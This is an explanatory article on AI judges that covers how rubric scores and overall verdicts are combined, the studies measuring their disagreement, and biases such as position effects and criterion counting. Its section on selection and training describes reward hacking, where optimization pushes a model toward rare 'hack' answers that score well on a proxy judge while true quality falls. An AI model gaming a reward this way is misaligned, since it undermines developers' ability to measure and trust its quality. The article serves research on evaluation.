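# When an AI judge's overall verdict and its rubric scores disagree

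## How AI judges give overall verdicts and rubric scores

An AI judge is a language model that grades the output of another model. Developers use AI judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because a program can't check much of what people ask language models for, such as medical advice, an essay or a contract summary, against an answer key. The judge receives the user's question, the answer and some grading instructions, and returns a grade, often with a written rationale. Some judges are general-purpose models that follow a prompt, while others have had extra training on graded examples.

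An overall verdict is a single score for a whole answer, or a choice between two answers. A rubric is a list of written criteria for a good answer, often with weights. A judge with a rubric can decide on each criterion separately, and each decision is called a criterion judgment. The two kinds of grade often disagree, even when the same model gives both. For example, a judge may rate an answer 8 out of 10 but find that it meets fewer than half of the criteria.

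The disagreement matters because people and systems rely on the grades. Benchmark operators use them to rank models. Some systems generate several answers to a question and show the user only the one with the highest grade. Developers also use grades as the reward in training, so a model learns to produce whatever the judge scores highly.

### Scoring one answer or comparing two

A judge can score one answer at a time (pointwise judging) or choose the better of two (pairwise judging). The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives typical prompts for both, along with a variant that includes a reference answer to grade against. Pairwise judging is common where developers collect preferences, while pointwise judging suits tasks that need an absolute number, such as a reward or a student's mark, as *RealMath-Eval* (2026) notes.

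The format of a judgment affects how much information it preserves. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 grade the same 7,000 pairs of answers by scoring each answer separately and by comparing the two directly. On a scale of 0 to 100, GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct values and gave both answers the same score in 59.8% of pairs. When asked directly which answer was better, it declared a tie in 3.9%. Picking the winner by separate (pointwise) scores captured 21.1% of the improvement that a perfect judge would have achieved over a random pick, compared with 61.2% for direct comparison. Some of the pairs were very easy, which inflates these figures, and the advantage of direct comparison did not hold in every stricter test with four candidates. Still, when GPT-5 had scored two answers equally but the reference labels favoured one,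 direct comparison found the better answer 78.5% of the time. Some apparent contradictions between a judge's scores and its verdict may therefore be due only to rounding in the scores.

### Four ways to reach an overall result

Rubrics come from education, where teachers use them to make marking consistent. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics for language models, distinguish analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions such as accuracy and clarity, from atomic rubrics, which reduce every criterion to a yes-or-no question. With or without a rubric, a judge's work can end in a single number by four routes:

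- A rubric-free judge gives an overall verdict without seeing a rubric. The prompt may ask for nothing more than the overall quality on a scale of 1 to 10.
- In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall score. The model itself settles how much each criterion counts, and nobody can inspect how.
- A judge can write its criterion judgments and an overall verdict in one reply. Language models produce text from left to right, so whichever part comes first can influence the other, but no arithmetic ties them together.
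- In explicit aggregation, the judge decides on each criterion separately and a fixed formula combines the results.

The names for implicit and explicit aggregation come from Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, who trained models on both kinds of score. Their formula for explicit aggregation is a normalized weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = \frac{w_1c_1 + w_2c_2 + \dots + w_kc_k}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_k}$$

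Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight puts every score on the same scale, however many criteria a prompt has. In the strictest version, the judge decides each criterion in a separate call to the model, without seeing its other decisions. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for rubric grading, does this by default to limit the halo effect, the tendency of a general impression, or of one trait, to affect the scores for other traits.

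One rubric that Gunjal and colleagues published shows how far apart the four results can be. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The textbook formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer is to give only about 150 at first, because rapid correction is risky. Suppose a model answers: "Give about 150 mEq over the first four hours. This is deliberately less than the full deficit, since correcting too fast causes complications."

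| Criterion (shortened) | Weight | True of this answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula for the bicarbonate requirement | 5 | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | Yes |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 4 | Yes |
| Shows the calculation step by step | 3 | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | No |
| Interprets the base deficit as severe acidosis | 2 | No |
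| Omits the risk of correcting too fast | −1 | No |

A judge without a rubric might give this answer 8 out of 10, since the dose matches the reference and the reason is sound. With the rubric in its prompt, the same judge might give it 6 because the calculation is missing. If the judge filled in the table and then added a verdict in the same reply, it might give 7. These three scores are invented, but the rubric is real. Explicit aggregation allows only one score, 0.41, because the answer earns 9 of the 22 positive points.

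The same criterion judgments can produce different scores, depending mainly on how the formula treats penalties. Leaving negative weights out of the denominator gives the 0.41. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) instead gives credit for every penalty that an answer avoids, which yields 10 out of 23, or 0.43. For their own training runs, Gunjal and colleagues replaced the numerical weights with fixed values for four labels (1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall), which gives the same answer a score of 0.49.

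### Selection, training and proxies

The simplest way to use a judge's scores is best-of-n selection, in which a model generates *n* answers to one prompt, the judge scores them all, and the system keeps the top one. The judge therefore needs to rank answers to the same prompt well. In Landesberg's example, four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, the system picks at random and gets 0.74 on average, however well the judge tells easy prompts from hard ones. Something close to this happened in his main test, which used 5,000 prompts with four answers each. GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 overall but at only 0.27 within prompts, and selection by those scores captured 21% of the possible gain.

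Reinforcement learning uses the judge's scores as reward to train the model itself. The model writes answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to the same prompt (16 in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues) and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Answers above the average become more likely and those below it less likely, so the model learns only from differences within the group.

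Selection and training both optimize for the score, which is only a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for the quality developers want. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), higher proxy scores tend to go along with better answers at first. Strong optimization then tends to push the model towards unusual outputs, for which the proxy was never a good guide, and superficial features start to dominate the score. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A signal is gameable when optimization can raise its score without a matching rise in quality.

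*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains a small numerical case. A model gives one of three answers to a prompt:

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Rare "hack" | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy looks reliable on ordinary samples because it ranks the good answer above the mediocre one and the hack rarely appears. A single random answer has an average quality of 0.74. Best-of-4 selection by proxy score raises that to 0.84, but best-of-100 lowers it to 0.47, because a hundred samples contain the hack 87% of the time and the proxy ranks it first. The average proxy score still rises, from 0.55 to 0.61 to 0.64, so someone tracking only that score would miss the drop in quality.

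Gao, Schulman and Hilton found this rise and fall experimentally, with both best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a separate "gold-standard" scoring model in place of the target, which nobody can measure directly at that scale. Similarly, in studies of AI judges, the training judge supplies the reward, and a stronger reference judge that is not used in training scores the same answers as a check. Mahmoud and colleagues use a panel of three frontier models for this check and call it a stronger reference, not ground truth.

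### Why rubrics displaced single scores

Until about 2023, overall verdicts and single preference scores were the norm. Chen and colleagues give several reasons for the later shift to rubrics. A single score could not show why an answer had failed. Reinforcement learning was working very well in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the result, and developers wanted something comparable for medicine, writing and other open-ended work. Models had also become good enough to apply detailed criteria. By 2025 and 2026, researchers were using rubrics directly as training rewards. Rao and Callison-Burch add that separate criteria let a developer measure which ones a judge applies unreliably and which ones a model keeps failing.

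Rubrics also gained a reputation for safety. Chen and colleagues write that splitting quality into explicit, checkable criteria makes evaluation "harder to game". In support, they cite a mathematical argument that, for any finite fixed set of criteria, some true reward function exists that the set fails completely to capture. They present this as a reason why single scores fail, but as stated it applies just as much to a fixed rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues take the opposing view that a rubric-based reward is still a proxy, and that a model in training learns to pass the rubric as the training judge applies it.

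### HealthBench

Many of the experiments on this question use HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI introduced in 2025. Chen and colleagues report that it has 5,000 conversations, for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria. Each criterion belongs to one of five axes (accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following) and carries positive or negative points. As Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) explain in *JHealthBench-L*, a conversation's score is the total points for the criteria met divided by the maximum positive points, and a model's overall score is the average across conversations, clipped to between 0 and 1. The standard grader, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, handles each criterion in a separate request, so one pass through the benchmark takes tens of thousands of judge calls.

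*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of how penalties work. A clinician describes a haemophilia patient who is still bleeding and whose blood pressure is falling. The rubric gives 10 points for immediately telling the user to call for help, 7 for mentioning fluid resuscitation and 8 for specific dosing, and subtracts 10 if the answer never directs the user to emergency help. An answer that covered fluids but neither emergency help nor dosing earned 7 − 10 = −3 points out of a possible 25.

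Most HealthBench criteria apply to only one conversation, but 34 physician-consensus criteria recur across conversations. These cover behaviour on which the physician panel strongly agreed, such as referring emergencies and responding properly under uncertainty. OpenAI also published physicians' own grades on these criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) counts 60,896 grades on 29,511 answer-criterion pairs, with two to five physicians grading each pair. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs, and GPT-4.1 agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another.

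That comparison is the usual evidence that an AI judge can stand in for doctors on HealthBench, but it covers only the 34 shared "consensus" criteria and may not hold for the tens of thousands of specific ones. *MeditronFO* (2026) regraded one model with Gemma-4-31B, which matches physicians' grades on the consensus criteria about as well as physicians match each other. The model scored 6.9 points higher on the full benchmark and 6.4 points lower on the consensus criteria than in OpenAI's published results, which used GPT-4.1 as the grader.

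## What counts as a contradiction between a verdict and its rubric scores

A judge might rate the bicarbonate answer 8 out of 10 overall while its criterion judgments add up to 0.41. These numbers do not contradict each other on their own, because there is no set rule for converting an 8 into rubric points. A contradiction is easier to establish when the judge ranks two answers. If the overall verdict favours one answer and the criterion scores favour the other, either the judge has made a mistake or the two grades rest on different assumptions about what matters.

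Five situations can look like a contradiction, and few of them are errors of logic:

| Situation | Error of logic? |
|---|---|
| The verdict favours an answer that is worse on some criterion and better on none | Yes, if the rubric lists everything that should count |
| The verdict reverses the rubric's declared weighted sum | Yes, if the judge had to apply those weights |
| Each answer is better on some criterion, and the rubric does not say how to trade them off | No, but the verdict needs an extra assumption |
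| The same judge gives different verdicts when asked again | No, this is random error |
| Separate scores and a direct comparison of the same answers do not match | Usually not, since rounding and noise can both cause it |

### When the criterion scores settle the winner

One answer dominates another if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. Choosing the dominated answer is a mistake whatever the criteria's weights, as long as they are all positive and nothing outside the rubric matters. A judge working without the rubric can consider other things, so if it chooses the dominated answer, it may be responding to a real flaw in the other answer that the rubric's author forgot to list.

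AI judges rarely choose a dominated answer. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, showed six open-weight models a rubric and two short answers and asked which answer was better overall. When one answer dominated, the models chose it 96% to 99% of the time.

Declared weights determine which answer should score higher in many more pairs. Suppose a second answer to the bicarbonate question applies the textbook formula correctly, shows its working, notes the severe acidosis and recommends the full 780 mEq without mentioning any danger. It earns 12 of the 22 points, or 0.55, compared with 0.41 for the answer with the right dose. A judge that prefers the right dose has reversed the order given by the weighted sum. If it was told to apply the weights, it has made an error, even though it picked the safer treatment. The reversal shows that the verdict and the formula disagree,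 but not which of them is wrong.

Weighting every criterion equally does not avoid this problem. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives an example in which one answer names Paris as the capital of France and another gets the capital wrong but includes a heading and a friendly closing. With equal weights, the wrong answer scores higher, so the paper treats the choice of weights as a problem in its own right.

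### A test of what the rubric supports

Many judging prompts list criteria without weights. For example, *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) told judges to consider factors such as helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. If one answer is more accurate and the other more creative, that list does not determine which one wins.

Pan and colleagues turn this idea into a formal test. Let $x_k$ be the difference between answers A and B on criterion $k$, positive if A is better and negative if B is better. Let $W$ be the set of admissible weightings, meaning all the weightings that the rubric allows. The rubric supports A only if A wins under every one of them:

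$$\min_{w \in W} \sum_k w_k x_k > 0$$

It supports B only if the largest possible value of the same sum is below zero. In every other case, the rubric leaves the winner undecided.

Their example is a question about how to get to campus. Answer A says that walking is free and that the bus is faster for longer trips. Answer B gives one short recommendation.

| Criterion | A | B | Weighting 1 | Weighting 2 |
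|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | Pass | Fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | Pass | Fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | Fail | Pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | Fail | Pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| **Result (A to B)** | | | **0.70 to 0.30** | **0.30 to 0.70** |

The rubric allows both weightings and everything between them, so A's lead can be anything from +0.40 to −0.40. A judge can score every criterion correctly here and have no basis in the rubric for naming a winner. The winner can depend on the weights even when A is better on four of five criteria. Equal weights put A ahead by 0.60, but a weight of 0.6 on the fifth criterion and 0.1 on each of the others puts B ahead by 0.20.

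The same test covers cases where the criterion scores do settle the winner. If the rubric gives exact weights, $W$ contains a single weighting and the test compares two weighted sums. If the rubric allows any weights above zero, an answer is guaranteed to win only if it dominates the other, which is known as the strict Pareto rule. A rubric's author can also choose a set in between, such as one where no criterion counts more than twice as much as another. Narrowing the set this way can decide more pairs, but it never reverses a winner that the wider set already supported. The test assumes that a strength on one criterion can make up for a weakness on another, so a veto such as "any unsafe answer loses" needs a separate rule.

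Pan and colleagues use the term silent value completion for cases where a judge names a winner without support from the rubric and without stating the extra assumption behind the choice. The term describes only what the judge writes, not how the model reached its decision.

### What AI judges do with undecided pairs

To measure this behaviour, Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench, a set of 4,200 pairs of answers to simple generated tasks such as addition and unit conversion. Each answer passes or fails five criteria: correctness, completeness, format, brevity and use of a required word. A program checks all five, so the criterion scores are not in doubt. One task is to pick the larger of 66 and 11. Both answers correctly give 66, but one omits a required supporting fact and the other exceeds the nine-word limit. The set contains 1,345 such conflicts, 2,566 pairs with a dominant answer and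 289 pairs equal on every criterion.

In the main test, the judges received the strict Pareto rule and a list showing which answer was better on each criterion, instead of the answers themselves. The prompt required them to mark every conflict as undetermined and banned extra weights, priorities and majority voting. Six open-weight models took the test without step-by-step reasoning. None made a mistake on the dominant or equal pairs, so they could read the list and apply the rest of the rule. But they still picked winners in some of the conflicts, from 9% of them for Mistral-Small-24B to 81% for GLM-4-9B.

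Most of these picks depended on the order of the answers. The six models made 2,233 unsupported picks in the original order, and only 577 of them went to the same answer when A and B swapped places. GLM-4-9B chose the first answer in both orders on 766 conflicts. All 577 stable picks went to the answer that was better on more criteria, although the prompt had banned that majority rule. No model made a stable pick when the criteria split evenly.

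Step-by-step reasoning almost eliminated the violations. Three models judged every possible combination of results on five criteria, with and without reasoning. They made 2,075 unsupported picks without reasoning and only 2 in 9,720 judgments with it. In one of those two, the model identified a four-to-one conflict between the criteria and then chose the option that won on four.

These tests measure whether a judge follows an explicit instruction to hold back from naming a winner, which ordinary judging prompts do not contain. When Pan and colleagues asked which answer was better overall and allowed a tie, the six models named a winner in 97% to 100% of the conflicts tested. Naming a winner did not violate that prompt, and the required format left no room for an explanation.

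The researchers therefore gave a stronger reasoning model, GPT-6.1-sol, the full answers and room to explain its verdicts. It judged 200 conflicts with the answers in both orders, making 400 judgments. With the Pareto rule in the prompt, it marked all 400 as undetermined. Without any rule on trade-offs, it named a winner in 176, although "undetermined" was still an option. In 119 of the 400 judgments (29.8%), the reply gave no reason why one criterion should outweigh another, and 52 of those replies contained only the criterion results and the verdict.

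GPT-6.1-sol also tended to count criteria. It named a winner in 5% of conflicts where the criteria split one against one, 66% where they split two against one and 96% where they split four against one. When it named a winner in an uneven split, it always chose the answer that more criteria favored.

The 29.8% figure comes from artificial tasks with arbitrary criteria, such as a required word. GPT-6.1-sol stated its assumption more often on more realistic material. Pan and colleagues also gave it 73 pairs of answers from MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compare each pair on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. The model reported a conflict between these criteria in 37 judgments and named a winner in 36 of them. It stated its assumption in 29 of those 36, left it out in six and was ambiguous in one.

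### Whose criterion scores?

MultiPref also shows that a verdict can disagree with human ratings without any trade-off, because the model judged the individual criteria differently. On 23 of the 73 pairs, all four human raters agreed that each answer was better on something. The prompt stated that the strict Pareto rule supports no winner in such cases. GPT-6.1-sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgments, and three Qwen models did so in 25 of 46, 35 of 46 and 25 of 29. All these verdicts followed the rule, because the model's own criterion judgments showed one answer dominating, without the conflict found in the human ratings. A check that only compared each verdict with the model's own criterion judgments would therefore pass them all.

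This effect can be large, as the human data show. Pan and colleagues applied the strict Pareto rule to each rater's criterion scores and compared the result with the same rater's overall choice. The two conflicted in only 16 of 2,707 comparisons (0.6%). They then replaced the rater's criterion scores with the average of the other three raters' scores, keeping everything else the same, and conflicts rose to 780 (28.8%). Averaging does not explain the increase, because using a single other rater's scores gave a similar result (29.9%, against 0.6% with the rater's own scores, on 2,175 comparisons).

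People almost never choose an answer that their own criterion scores show to be dominated. Part of that consistency may be a halo effect, since the same person gave both the scores and the overall choice. Even so, when the overall verdict comes from one judge and the rubric scores from another, a large share of the apparent contradictions could be differences of opinion about the criteria.

The human raters also disagreed about trade-offs. On seven of the 23 pairs where all four saw the same conflict, they differed on which answer was better overall. On four of those seven, even raters with identical criterion scores disagreed.

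A larger dataset, HUMAINE, shows how often people's overall choices follow the balance of the criteria. Its participants compared conversations with two models on task performance, communication style, fluidity of interaction, and trust, ethics and safety, and also chose an overall winner. The strict Pareto rule decides 78.0% of its 30,425 evaluation comparisons. Pan and colleagues then required each criterion's weight to lie between 0.20 and 0.40, which also decides conflicts where three criteria favour one answer and one favours the other. Coverage rose by 2.5 percentage points, to 80.5%. They also tested a rule with equal weights that decides two-against-one splits. Their counts yield the following rates, leaving out comparisons that the participant called an overall tie:

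| How the four criteria split | Overall choice went against the majority of criteria |
|---|---|
| No criterion favours the other answer | 196 of 22,437 (0.9%) |
| Three against one | 28 of 723 (3.9%) |
| Two against one, with one tied | 263 of 2,002 (13.1%) |

Counting criteria therefore predicts people's overall preferences fairly well, at least on these four broad criteria, but less well as the split gets closer. The choice of admissible weights can also prevent the other criteria from overriding a particular one. When the researchers let safety carry up to 0.55 of the weight, the test named no winner in the 238 three-against-one cases where safety was the lone criterion on the other side. It still named a winner in the 518 cases where the lone criterion was something else.

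### Judges that agree on the attributes and differ on the winner

If a rubric doesn't specify how to weigh its criteria against each other, different judges may weigh them differently. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 21 AI judges and 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets. Each judge chose an overall winner and, in separate calls, compared the answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and level of detail.

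The judges agreed on attributes far more than on winners. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on which answer had more of a given attribute 85.9% of the time, compared with 91.9% when they chose the same winner. In one case, 19 judges compared two home-workout plans and split 8 to 11 on which was better. All 19 rated plan B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent judgment on insight rated plan A more insightful.

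These averages overstate how much the judges agree on what matters most. Cao and colleagues counted a judgment only if it stayed the same when they swapped the answers, which removes many doubtful cases, and they left out two judges with a severe position bias. Many of the attributes are also simple descriptions. When judges disagreed on the winner, they agreed on the correctness of the final answer only 66.0% of the time and on factual accuracy 64.2% of the time, compared with 91.5% for harmfulness, so some disagreements about winners must come from disagreements about facts.

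A stricter comparison comes closer to isolating differences in priorities. Cao and colleagues looked at cases where two judges had both given stable judgments on at least 20 of the same attributes and agreed on all of them. The judges still chose different winners in 14.5% of these cases. This figure doesn't isolate priorities either, because the judges might have differed on attributes for which one of them gave no stable judgment.

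The researchers also estimated how much each attribute influenced each judge, by fitting a regression that predicts the judge's overall choices from its attribute judgments. The weights for one judge were nearly the same when estimated from different halves of the data (reliability of 0.91 to 0.99), while the weights of different judges had an average correlation of only 0.61. Using the same attribute judgments for all the judges did not make their weights more alike. For example, following instructions had more weight than correctness for Gemma-4-31B, and empathy had more weight than correctness for Gemma-3-27B. The weights therefore seem to be fairly stable within each judge but different between judges, so changing the judge can change the winner even when everyone agrees on the criteria.

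### Noise between repeated calls

Random sampling can also cause a disagreement between a verdict and its rubric scores. Language models usually pick each word with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini to compare the same two answers 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a question differed from the most common one. The rate exceeded 20% for 28% of the questions and reached 56% for one.

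Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero reduced the average to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Two prompts with the same meaning but slightly different wording led to different majority verdicts in 5 of 20 cases.

These rates are probably higher than a typical user would see. Yagubyan tested only two older models and chose pairs of good answers that were close in quality. He also shuffled the order of the answers, so some of the changes may come from position bias. According to *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), which discusses inconsistency in general, the comparisons that contribute most to it are often the ones that matter least for ranking models. The paper therefore treats inconsistency rates as an unreliable guide to how well a judge recovers human rankings.

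Noise alone will probably produce some mismatches between a single overall verdict and a single set of criterion scores. Repeating the calls to the judge helps identify them. In Yagubyan's data, a majority vote over 11 calls matched the 50-call result 95% of the time, compared with 87% for a single call.

### Separate scores against a direct comparison

A judge can also give inconsistent results when it scores two answers separately and then compares them directly. *TrustJudge* counts a conflict when the answer with the lower score wins the comparison, when the scores differ but the comparison is a tie, or when the scores are equal but one answer wins. On about 10,800 pairs with a five-point scale, Wang and colleagues found conflicts in 23.3% for Llama-3.1-70B, 28.0% for GPT-4o and 36.7% for the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B.

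Only the first of these situations is a true reversal. If rounding causes many of the other conflicts, a finer scale should make them rarer, and a 100-point scale did lower the rate from 23.3% to 17.9% for Llama-3.1-70B and from 28.0% to 24.0% for GPT-4o.

Wang and colleagues recovered more detail from the probabilities the judge assigned to each score. In one of their examples, a judge gives a 62% probability to a score of 3 and a 38% probability to a score of 4, so its most likely score is 3 but its expected score is about 3.4. Using expected scores on the finer scale lowered the conflict rate to 14.9% for Llama-3.1-70B but only to 22.6% for GPT-4o, so lost detail in the scores explains only some of the conflicts. The remaining conflicts include ties. The method for direct comparisons recorded a tie whenever the judge changed its verdict after a swap, and such a tie conflicts with even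 the smallest difference in scores.

Judging each criterion separately, as in an analytic rubric, does not remove the mismatch. On a separate set of 120 questions, Wang and colleagues asked three models about factuality, coherence and helpfulness, with a separate prompt for each. The average conflict rates were between 46% and 52%. These rates were higher than in the main test, but the narrower prompts may not be the reason, because the questions also differed.

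Researchers disagree about whether to trust scores or direct comparisons when the scores are almost equal. In Yagubyan's experiment, the two answers' average scores differed by only 0.19 points on a 10-point scale for one judge and 0.36 for the other, while a single score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points. The judges still picked winners, and he concludes that a forced choice can suggest quality differences that do not exist. Landesberg's results with GPT-5 favor direct comparison, which usually found the better answer when the scores were tied. These findings are compatible because Yagubyan's pairs had no independent label for the better answer, so his data cannot show whether the judges detected small differences or picked winners where there were none. Running the comparison in both orders can help distinguish these cases, because a preference that does not reflect a real difference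 is less likely to stay the same.

Direct comparisons can also contradict each other. *ELSPR* (2025) gives an example with three answers, each of which is best on a different criterion:

| Answer | Rigour | Richness | Vividness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Worst | Middle |
| B | Middle | Best | Worst |
| C | Worst | Middle | Best |

A judge that picks the answer that wins on more criteria can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each time by two criteria to one. *ELSPR* (2025) uses this case to explain why AI judges' preferences are sometimes circular. A weighted sum of fixed scores can't produce such a circle, because it puts the answers in a single order. A set of verdicts can therefore contain a logical error even when each verdict is defensible by itself. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) uses one measure for verdicts that change when the answers swap places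 and another for the number of preferences that would have to change to give a consistent ranking. A judge can do well on the first and badly on the second.

### Is filling in the trade-offs the judge's job?

One could object that an overall verdict is meant to settle the trade-offs a rubric leaves open. Nobody can specify in advance how much completeness to give up for brevity on every question. People who give overall ratings routinely make such choices, and in the HUMAINE data their choices usually seem to follow the balance of the criteria. On this view, a judge that engages in silent value completion is just following its prompt.

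The objection is right that these verdicts are not errors of logic. If the prompt asks which answer is better overall, a judge can name a winner in an undecided case without breaking any rule. Such a verdict is not evidence that the judge ignored its criterion scores. For the same reason, low schematic adherence (the share of variance in overall verdicts that the criterion scores explain) does not by itself prove that a judge is irrational, and neither does a conflict between a rubric-based judge and a rubric-free one after training.

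But the objection depends on the judge making sensible and steady trade-offs, and the evidence for that is mixed. Cao and colleagues found stable priorities within each judge. When Pan and colleagues used the ordinary prompt on TradeoffBench, however, even the best-fitting single set of weights left 13% to 32% of a model's choices in undecided cases unexplained, depending on the model. These were all simple tasks with the same five criteria, so a thoughtful judge would probably have had little reason to vary its weights from one question to another. The order of the answers also strongly affected the verdicts.

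The tendency to count criteria is another weakness, because the count depends on how the author divided the rubric. In the travel example, the criteria split two against two. If the author had added "uses a single sentence" next to the 12-word limit, a one-sentence answer B would lead three to two, although the new criterion adds almost nothing. *Not All Criteria Matter* describes the same problem with equal weights, which give repeated credit when criteria overlap. A judge that counts this way isn't applying an expert's sense of which criteria matter most, which would be the reason to ask for an overall verdict.

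Developers can instead state the trade-offs openly and check them against human choices. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute judgments and learned new weights for them from labelled examples. Average agreement with the reference labels on new pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. Results were less encouraging with only a few examples per person. Pan and colleagues estimated the admissible weights of 80 MultiPref raters from at most four of each rater's earlier choices. For two raters, no weighting fitted the choices. The estimated weights decided 110 more comparisons than the strict Pareto rule. The rater had a clear preference in 106 of these, and the weights contradicted it in 16.

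## How much of the overall verdict the criterion scores explain

A single judgment can show that a verdict conflicts with its criterion scores, but not how closely a judge's verdicts follow those scores in general. Researchers measure this by collecting many judgments that contain both and testing how well the criterion scores predict the verdict. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) called this measure schematic adherence and found it to be low for most of the judges tested. A later study with a similar calculation found high values. The difference probably has a lot to do with how the two studies collected their scores, and both high and low values are hard to interpret.

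### The calculation

The first step is a linear regression. If judgment $i$ contains an overall verdict $o_i$ and scores $f_{i1}$ to $f_{ik}$ on $k$ criteria, the regression assumes that

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 f_{i1} + \dots + \beta_k f_{ik} + \epsilon_i$$

Least-squares regression finds the weights $\beta$ that minimize the sum of the squared errors $\epsilon_i^2$. These weights are estimated from the judge's behaviour, and the judge may never have stated any.

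A second regression adds the square of each score and the product of every pair of scores. This polynomial version can represent rules such as "good style counts for little if the answer is wrong". With five criteria, the linear version has 6 coefficients and the polynomial version has 21.

The quality of each fit is its R²:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (o_i - \hat{o}_i)^2}{\sum_i (o_i - \bar{o})^2}$$

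Here $\hat{o}_i$ is the verdict the regression predicts and $\bar{o}$ is the average verdict. R² is 1 if the criterion scores predict every verdict exactly, and 0 if they predict no better than always guessing the average. Schematic adherence is the larger of the two R² values, which in practice is the polynomial one because extra terms can't worsen a fit to the same data.

A low R² means that one fixed formula does not reproduce the judge's verdicts from its criterion scores. The judge may be responding to something outside the rubric, changing its weights from question to question, or answering partly at random, and R² alone does not distinguish between these explanations.

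### Four judges on Arena-Hard Auto

Feuer and colleagues used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. For each question, the judge received a model's answer and the answer of a fixed baseline model, such as GPT-4. In a single reply, it compared the two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, considered how much each criterion should count for that kind of question, and then gave an overall verdict. The judgments on each criterion and the overall verdict all used five levels, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", which the researchers converted to a scale of 1 to 5. The prompt instructed the judge to use no other criteria and to choose a tie when in doubt.

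| Judge | Linear R² | Polynomial R² | Unexplained | Criterion labels missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.703 | 0.738 | 26.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.518 | 0.554 | 44.6% | 8.0% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.459 | 0.481 | 51.9% | 0.6–2.7% |
| QwQ-32B, without | 0.369–0.376 | 0.394–0.400 | 60.0–60.6% | 0.8–5.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.260 | 0.292 | 70.8% | 7.9–40.2% |
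| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without | 0.068–0.101 | 0.095–0.126 | 87.4–90.5% | 13.5–21.3% |

The last column shows how often the software failed to extract a criterion label from the judge's reply, across the different sets of models that each judge graded.

The square root of the unexplained share is the typical prediction error as a fraction of the spread of the verdicts, which makes these numbers easier to interpret. For GPT-4o-mini, the error is about half the spread. For DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning, it is 93% to 95% of the spread, so knowing all five criterion scores hardly helps to predict the verdict, even though the judge had written those scores a few lines earlier. Reasoning raised the explained share for both open-weight models and more than doubled it for DeepSeek-R1-32B.

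Feuer and colleagues conclude that many popular judges do not apply the rubric as instructed. The DeepSeek result fits that conclusion, but it could also arise because the judge weighted the criteria differently from question to question. The judge was instructed to choose weights for each question, whereas the regression uses one set of weights for all 500. Suppose a judge decides by accuracy alone on half the questions and by clarity alone on the other half. If the two scores are uncorrelated and equally spread out, a single regression explains only 50% of the variance in the verdicts, even though every verdict follows the criteria exactly. Feuer and colleagues define a version with separate weights for clusters of similar questions, but their headline figures use a single set.

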